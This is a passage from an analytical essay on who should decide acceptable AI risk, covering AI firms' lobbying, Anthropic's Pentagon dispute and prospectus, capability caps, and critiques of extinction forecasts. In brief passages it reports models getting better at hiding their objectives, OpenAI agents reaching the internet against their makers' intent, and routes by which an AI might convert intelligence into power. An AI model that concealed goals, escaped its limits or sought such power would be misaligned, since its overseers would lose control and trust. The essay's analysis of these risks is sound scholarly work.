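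The heads of AI companies say openly that the danger could be enormous, whereas tobacco firms spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic still keeps building more capable systems. No federal law requires the company to get permission first, although the government showed in June 2026 that it could step in afterwards.

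### Private authority and Lazar's question

Suppose a company owns a dam above a town. Its engineers decide how high to let the water rise, and the people below, who didn't choose the engineers and can't read the gauges, have to live with that decision. The company has private authority, meaning that it makes decisions affecting other people without being part of the state, and those people and their government accept that the decisions are the company's to make. Governments usually limit this authority by setting a maximum water level and sending an inspector. The companies building the most advanced AI have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable and measured that risk themselves.

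The philosopher Seth Lazar has written about when this kind of power is acceptable. His *Automatic Authorities* (2024) treats one party as having power over another if it can change how the other's life goes, what options they have, or what they believe and want. The power is greater if the effects are larger, cover more of a person's life or reach more people. Lazar counts exposing people to risk as well as harming them, so an AI company could have power over a farmer who has never used a computer.

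In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar argues that governing power can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Lazar was writing mainly about systems such as search engines and social networks, but the last condition also raises the question of who authorised AI companies to decide how much risk everybody else should run.

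A company could say that its customers authorised it to take the risk by buying the product, but customers can consent only for themselves. It could say that the law allows whatever it does not forbid, and that nobody asks who authorised a baker to bake. But a bad loaf harms few people, and food law covers it anyway. Or the company could say that somebody less careful would build the same thing if it stopped. This may be a good reason to prefer that company to its rivals, but it does not authorise the company to take the risk.

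### Honest notice or a bid for advantage

If the heads of AI companies mean what they say, the people building the technology are warning that it is dangerous, and the natural response is regulation. Sceptics suspect a sales pitch, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors and gets the person giving the warning meetings with prime ministers. Some also suspect regulatory capture, in which the warnings help large firms obtain rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals cannot.

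That suspicion arises because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a compulsory audit cost every developer $10 million a quarter, it would take about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but half that of a start-up earning $20 million a quarter. Exempting small developers would remove most of the large companies' advantage, so whether a company supports rules that apply only to firms of its own size helps show its motives. It also matters whether the company takes the same position with officials in private as in public, keeps to it when the political mood changes, and gives up money for it.

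OpenAI has been inconsistent about regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported that the company had privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. At Senator Cruz's hearing in 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because someone could want licences for future superintelligence and still think GPT-3 harmless. But Altman's testimony shifted in the same direction as senators' support for regulation.

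Anthropic's record fits somewhat better with the view that its warnings about AI risk are sincere than with the view that they are self-serving. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken a bill on catastrophic risks, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a narrower law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the idea that it wanted to burden small rivals. But the law mostly required companies to publish safety plans, which Anthropic already did, so it would have had to change little to comply.

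AI companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that fights strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. American law requires companies to report how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took.

An AI company can support regulation both because it worries about the risks and because it expects to profit. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. A law can be a good idea even if some of its supporters expect to profit from it.

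### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military contracts, not extinction risk, was the most expensive test of Anthropic's sincerity. US defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

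| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do business with it |
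| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the government in two courts |
| 26 March | Lin, in California, rules for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
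| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation before it by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the company thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Hegseth answered that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

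Hegseth's question was close to Lazar's, and he had a point. An arms maker that could forbid particular battles would share in military command without a mandate from voters. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer objects that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. But a seller's terms amount to a veto only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the talks collapsed.

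The government also did far more than change suppliers. On 27 February Hegseth ordered every company that dealt with the military to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence. Days earlier he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security, not a threat to it. She wrote in her order that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries.

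The D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling that the other designation was unlawful remained in effect. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

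Uncertainty about an AI system can lead judges to leave decisions about it to the executive branch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both treated this as a reason to leave the decision to Hegseth, while Anthropic had used the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". It did not weigh the interests of people whom the military might watch.

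The dispute is evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction, because the company told the court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic believes AI threatens human extinction, since a company may refuse to help with surveillance without believing that AI will kill everyone. Given Lin's findings, the government had democratic authority that Anthropic lacked but did not follow a legitimate procedure in using it. Congress could have settled much of the dispute by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful, which would have determined what "all lawful uses" meant.

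### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company first sells shares to investors, it publishes a prospectus that describes what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's section warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the abilities of the company's models may grow faster than its safety measures.

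Nolan also reports that Anthropic's models write much of its code, do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic expects that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This matters because insurers are often the first outsiders to put a price on a danger and insist on precautions.

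Before the filing, a commentary on the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that a signed legal document would be different. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes a prospectus better evidence than a speech. But they can also sue over important omissions, which gives lawyers a reason to include even dangers that nobody expects. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary.

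Direct Message News' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on 19 November, the first day of trading. Investors could have thought extinction likely and still bought the shares. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *V* the value of an Anthropic share if humanity survives, and *W* the value of another investment of the same price if humanity survives. An investor who wants the higher expected return compares (1 − *p*)*V* with (1 − *p*)*W*. The term (1 − *p*) appears on both sides, so the choice is the same whether *p* is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Shareholders have reason to care about lawsuits and smaller disasters, but the market gives them almost no reason to guard against extinction.

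Anthropic's corporate structure is supposed to make up for this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

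These arrangements may restrain greed, but they give the public no control, since humanity is the beneficiary but has no vote. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to strike the balance. In a listed company of this size, that means owning about $2 million in shares.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, says that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. Such a document would be useful to legislators and journalists. But members of the public who read it could not opt out of the danger, as investors can by choosing not to invest.

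On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Center had organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the critics objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what to do.

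The filing gives the charge some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan centers on self-improving AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Someone could sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it if they thought the race would happen anyway. But their fear would not limit what they do, so their sincerity would be a poor substitute for outside control.

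### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

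A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

An agreement might forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had proved that their safeguards worked. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1 in 2 lowers the perplexity to 2.

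Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, such as repairing a program. This can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a much more dangerous model.

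Kaplan objects to the measure, and a better measure might answer that objection. Deciding who judges the safeguards is harder. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limit would have little effect when a competitor was close behind. If companies judged one another, each would have a commercial reason to find fault with its rivals, and all would have a reason to keep the general standard low. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless the government approved it.

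The proposal is an ambiguous test of motives. A cap on capability affects the most advanced developers first and lets others catch up, so it helps rivals rather than shutting them out. But a company that had fallen behind might welcome a cap for that reason, and a voluntary agreement might persuade legislators to delay compulsory rules. Supporting a law that gave someone else the power to refuse would be better evidence of good faith. According to Mowshowitz, the filing indicates that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

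### Who would have the final say

An AI company can set its own limits, submit to auditors, apply for a licence or pass into public ownership. Each arrangement gives a different party the final decision on how much risk is acceptable.

| Arrangement | Who makes the final decision | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-limits | Executives and directors | Shareholders, and trustees where a company has them |
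| Statutory audit | Executives, unless the law lets a regulator act on the audit | The regulator and public opinion |
| Licensing | A public agency | The legislature and the courts |
| Public ownership | Ministers or the president | Voters |

AI companies can set limits on themselves quickly, and the people who set them understand the technology. Anthropic's limits on military use kept a particular product from particular users for a while, but the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. A company can also change its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing on its own, and nobody outside the company has a right to object.

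Audits required by law would help governments learn more of what the companies know. They would work only if the auditors could test models themselves and did not depend on the companies for future business. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from advising the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that concealed billions of dollars of debt. Even if an honest audit found a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, executives would still decide whether to proceed unless the law specified what must happen next.

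Licensing comes closest to answering Lazar's question, because a legislature could set the acceptable level of risk in public and tell an agency to refuse anything above it. A company could challenge a refusal in court, which would protect it from the kind of treatment Lin condemned. But the agency might be unable to check what applicants tell it. America's aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed. Paying enough to hire people from the leading AI laboratories would help an agency check applicants' claims, though some of those people would want to return to the laboratories. An agency can also be too cautious, since the public will blame it for a disaster but may never notice a medicine it delayed.

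Public ownership would remove the profit motive and give the decision to officials whom voters can remove. It would also have the government inspect what it builds. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. The government project Aschenbrenner proposes would face the same conflict, with more secrecy. After the events of February 2026, Americans might also wonder whether they want the same officials to own the model, choose its uses and decide what counts as disloyalty.

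The strongest arrangement is probably a licence backed by independent audits, with Congress setting the standard and courts reviewing the licensing agency's decisions. It would still be accountable only to Americans. A Kenyan would face the same risk of extinction as a Californian but could not vote for Congress, and her government would have a say only through an agreement with the United States.

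## Imagined futures and what they do in politics

Legislators who want to set an acceptable level of risk for superintelligence must first picture a machine that nobody has built, and most of the pictures available to them come from company heads, campaigners and science fiction. Sociologists of science study how people form such pictures and act on them. Some critics of the extinction warnings draw on this work to argue that the danger is a myth.

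### Expectations and performativity

In this field, an expectation is a claim about what a technology will do, which people act on now. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that many ventures in science and technology depend on such promises for momentum. This is especially true before there is a product to sell, when nobody has shown that the technology is useful but investors must keep paying. A firm raising money for superintelligence can only describe it, whereas a firm raising money for a bridge can point to existing bridges.

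People who portray the future in a certain way can prompt others to invest in it or plan for it, which helps to bring it about. Nerlich (2017) says these actions "pull those futures into the present". In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen describes performativity as the capacity of models, predictions and other scientific representations to change what they represent. The strength of this effect depends on the representation's reach, acceptance and relevance. Suppose a radio station predicts a petrol shortage, and drivers rush to fill their tanks until the pumps run dry. The prediction would have had much less effect if few people had been listening, if listeners had not believed it, or if most of them cycled to work.

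Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, came roughly true partly because chip makers believed it. They used it as a roadmap and planned their factories to keep up with it. A warning can have the opposite effect, since if people believe it and prevent the disaster, it may later look like a false alarm.

*Performativity Untangled* quotes a critic of the concept, the philosopher Uskali Mäki, who calls the newer uses of the word "impoverished" compared with J. L. Austin's original one. For Austin, saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising. The radio station's prediction did not itself empty the pumps, because drivers still had to decide to queue. Likewise, a forecast that America and China will race to build superintelligence may encourage a race, but both governments can still decide not to take part.

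### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of a good society that a whole country pursues through its scientific and technological projects. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim 2009) uses nuclear power as the example. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while South Korea's government promoted "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Other differences probably mattered too, since South Korea, unlike the United States, has to import nearly all its fuel.

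*Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) reviews how security scholars have used the idea of imaginaries. It quotes Jasanoff's later definition, which drops the link to a single nation and refers to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A company can therefore promote an imaginary, but one executive's private vision does not qualify because it is not collectively held. Extinction fits the definition badly because it is not a desirable future, and some scholars write about "apocalyptic imaginaries" instead. The phrase "imagined future" means a shared picture of the future, hoped for or feared, that guides decisions before there is evidence that it will happen.

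Biegon and colleagues find six properties of imaginaries that recur in the literature. People share imaginaries, use them to say how things ought to be, and define themselves and their enemies through them. Imaginaries also reflect and reinforce power, connect the future to the past and present, and have performative effects. Watts, one of the three, applies the idea to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme from the last years of the Obama presidency. He argues that the strategy shaped what American defence planners now regard as common sense about the geopolitical purpose of military AI. If so, planners had begun to see AI as a field of great-power competition well before ChatGPT appeared.

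According to the review, use of the word "imaginary" has grown faster than efforts to define it, and some scholars discuss several kinds of imaginary in one article without explaining how they relate. The review also notes that researchers have no agreed method. Most analyse official speeches and strategies, which reveal little about what ordinary people imagine, and they usually ask how a policy became possible instead of testing what caused it. They can show that Pentagon documents share a picture of the future, but it is much harder to show that the budget would have been different without it.

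### A forecast in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke at the EU's annual budget conference. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She concluded that the next budget would need to respond fast. The EU's long-term budget lasts seven years and is set by a binding regulation, so she was using a forecast about AI to argue for how a law should be designed. That July the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with more freedom to move money around.

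Scientists who asked for the evidence eventually learned that the Commission had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. In their open letter, which appears in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they call these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that more than 70 scientists had asked von der Leyen to retract the claim. In the letter, the scientists also warned that she was close to encouraging a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025).

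Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, connect the forecast to spending. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Governments have to commit land, electricity and money to data centres long before they know what AI will be able to do. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024.

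The speech did not cause all this. The Commission had published the AI Continent plan a month earlier, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had given it other reasons to want a flexible budget. The forecast, which nobody could check at the time, made the Commission's case more urgent.

The Commission's forecast was roughly right and held up better than the scientists expected, even though it came from people with a commercial interest. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague, but by late 2026 Anthropic's models were writing much of the company's code and doing a growing share of its research.

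In September 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Science|Business reported that she seemed to have taken the figure from a student's preprint that had been retracted four months earlier, after a university investigation.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a common way in which speculation turns into a demand. In one of his examples, if scientists could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair question about an imaginary situation, but it easily becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder now. This claim drops the "if" and turns a remote possibility into a duty to support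 the research programme.

The same slide is possible with AI:

1. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it could kill everyone.
2. Nobody can show that this won't happen.
3. So it will happen unless governments stop it.
4. So governments must act now, and anyone who objects is gambling with human life.

The mistake comes between the second step and the third. We cannot infer from the fact that something is possible how likely it is, how soon it might happen, or whether a particular law would help. The 2023 extinction statement avoids this mistake because the word "risk" keeps the claim conditional. Sanders's "rather be safe than sorry" comes closer to making it.

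Nordmann thought such arguments waste ethical concern, which he considered scarce. People who debate the rights of immortals have less time for the technologies changing lives today. He contrasted this with global warming, where politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume a scientific breakthrough. He also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that since nobody could be sure human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away, it was important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

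Nineteen years later, Bostrom's advice looks sensible, and one of Nordmann's own examples looks less convincing. He criticised the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and according to the minutes it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no trend to extrapolate. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had used a brain implant to communicate at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann could reply that the implant decodes attempted mouth movements, not thoughts, but the workshop's forecast was still closer than his criticism implied.

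These examples do not make the inference valid, since many other speculative technologies have come to nothing. But a mere possibility can sometimes justify a duty to act. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. This reasoning requires at least a rough estimate of the chance of a fire. Nordmann's criticism is therefore best read as a demand that people defend the "if" before moving on to the "then". Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, adds that speculation lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

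### Eighty-one papers about AI out of control

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used Nordmann's idea in a study published in AI and Ethics. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and chose 110 papers after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three researchers then read each paper, and they dropped 29, leaving 81.

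The analysis covered how the papers define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what they say about the conditions AI needs. Many papers compared machines with people, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or other mental states. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". Most described AI as continuing to improve, but almost none discussed the chips, money, electricity or politics it depends on.

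Bareis and colleagues describe calculations of probability as "very widespread" in the papers but give no count. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Several cite a survey in which experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. Other papers treat the timing as almost unknowable, and one suggests that AGI might be a "momentary flash" before superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues think both approaches put pressure on the reader, because numbers make an author look like an expert who can calculate the future, while the prospect of sudden change makes the chance to act seem about to disappear.

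Numbers can also have the opposite effect, making it clear again that the catastrophe is hypothetical (Nordmann's "if"). An author who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent is also saying that it probably will not happen, and critics can attack a figure more easily than the word "could". This is true whether or not the figure has any basis.

The study concludes that most of these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. That goes further than its method allows, because reading 81 papers can show that many authors argue badly but not how AI systems behave. The search also missed most of the debate, as Bareis and colleagues partly acknowledge. Much of it takes place in blogs, books and company reports, and critics of the extinction claim seem to publish in other journals.

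Bareis and colleagues also argue that the extinction story already shapes policy. Their first example is von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The official text (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*) shows that she quoted the Center for AI Safety's warning in full and said there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly. She used the warning to support her proposal for a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that reports on climate science. But she also praised the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the warning, and announced help for companies building AI, by letting start-ups train their models on Europe's supercomputers.

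Their American examples are weaker. They say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make fear of extinction central to American policy. Yet Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, attacks the picture itself. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts from the governance of digital technology. Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced an earlier version and summarised the three fallacies on which he thinks the fear of extinction rests:

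1. Machines can have a general intelligence like that of humans.
2. Machines will have human-like goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves.
3. A machine that calculates better than people will gain power over the physical world and its institutions.

Mueller's first objection looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which biologists usually do with specialised systems. Models from the same family also write software and solve research problems in physics. Their abilities are still uneven. The same month Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them. But a system can be dangerous without fitting a clear definition of intelligence, even if Mueller is right that "general intelligence"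 is a confused idea.

His second objection refutes the paper's claim that machines would fear death, but not the more careful version of the argument, because a chess program has no desires and can still take your queen. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet did not need human feelings to do something their makers had not intended.

The third is his best. Designing a protein does not give a machine control of a power station, and the US government could still make Anthropic take models offline. A defender of the extinction claim has to explain how a system would get from intelligence to power, perhaps by breaking into computers or by persuading and paying people to act for it. Most of the papers that Bareis and colleagues read skip this step. Companies are making it easier by giving AI agents access to more of their systems.

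### AGI as prophecy in security policy

Jon Lindsay, also of Georgia Tech, thinks that belief in AGI is itself a danger to security. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Some people expect a machine to bring paradise, others expect it to kill everyone, and Aschenbrenner expects it to bring decisive military power. Lindsay points out that AI firms benefit from these stories, while defence contractors and the officials who buy from them benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory.

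Lindsay also argues that the stories are contradictory. In a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, he finds AI described as both a source of order and a force that destabilises everything. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and he thinks this is why AGI can seem to justify whatever its promoters want. But many of the passages he quotes describe what could happen under different conditions, which is not a contradiction. AI might bring order if one country dominates and chaos if several compete.

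Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He defined AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area, and nobody had built one by December 2026. His confidence is much harder to defend, because he compared AI's successes to those of single-purpose machines that play chess and Go. A year later, the same general-purpose models were doing advanced work in several fields.

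His worries about ordinary policy do not depend on his forecast, because the mistakes he fears could happen whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never. He fears that officials who expect too much of AI will miscalculate and stumble into long wars, or spend on machines what they should have spent on people. He also expects an AI crash, which is another imagined future, and thinks it could do more harm to global security than any intelligence explosion.

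### Imagining a danger that nobody has seen

Governments cannot prepare for an unprecedented danger without imagining it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination" among American officials. Nuclear winter also began as an imagined future. In 1983 five scientists, including Carl Sagan, used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate the effects of smoke from burning cities. They calculated that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, but nobody could test this by experiment.

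The early research on nuclear winter was useful because others could check it. The scientists stated how much smoke they assumed, so others could change the figure and run the calculation again. By 1986 a more detailed model had produced much milder cooling, and in 2007 newer models suggested that the cold would last for about a decade. AI forecasts are rarely based on science that is so well understood, but forecasters can still say what they assume and what would change their minds. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lindsay dismisses as speculative science fiction, at least gives dates that readers can compare with events.

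Critics also go wrong when they treat the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. Probability theory shows why. The odds that a claim is true, after someone makes it, are

new odds = old odds × (chance they would say it if true ÷ chance they would say it if false).

If a company head would predict human-level AI whether or not it was coming, the prediction doesn't change the odds that it is. Showing that Amodei, Altman and Huang had a motive to make such predictions gave the Commission good reason to look for better evidence, but no reason to expect the opposite of what they said.

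The same scepticism should apply to hopeful futures. Lindsay quotes Hassabis predicting "an era of radical abundance", with new sources of energy and cures for terrible diseases. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise that AGI will transform society as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. National supremacy is an imagined future too, since no country has ever used a superintelligence to win a war. A president who calls extinction science fiction but spends billions to build superintelligence before China already accepts one premise of the extinction argument, that superintelligence can be built. If Mueller's argument worked, it would count against the race with China as well as the fear of extinction.

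*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the development of technology as saturated with formal and informal anticipation, so a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a picture of the future, usually one that resembles the recent past. An official who asks what evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of extinction should also ask what evidence supports a plan to triple the number of data centres.

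## How much evidence a state needs before it acts

Suppose a town council closes a bridge because an engineer has found cracks in its supports. Drivers who lose half an hour a day can read her report, hire their own engineer and argue about it at the next meeting. If the council had closed the bridge because a councillor dreamed that it collapsed, drivers would have nothing to check, and they would have a fair complaint even if the bridge later did collapse.

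Their complaint would appeal to public justification, the principle that a state may coerce people only for reasons that citizens with different views can assess and could accept. The American philosopher John Rawls, who developed one version of this idea, thought governments should settle the most basic political questions by relying on common sense and on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". The claim that AI could cause human extinction is very controversial.

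### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this requirement to estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
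2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by having a record of good forecasts.
3. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. No reliable theory predicts whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
5. Nobody can have a measurable record of forecasting such rare events.
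6. So a state should not restrict people on the strength of these probabilities.

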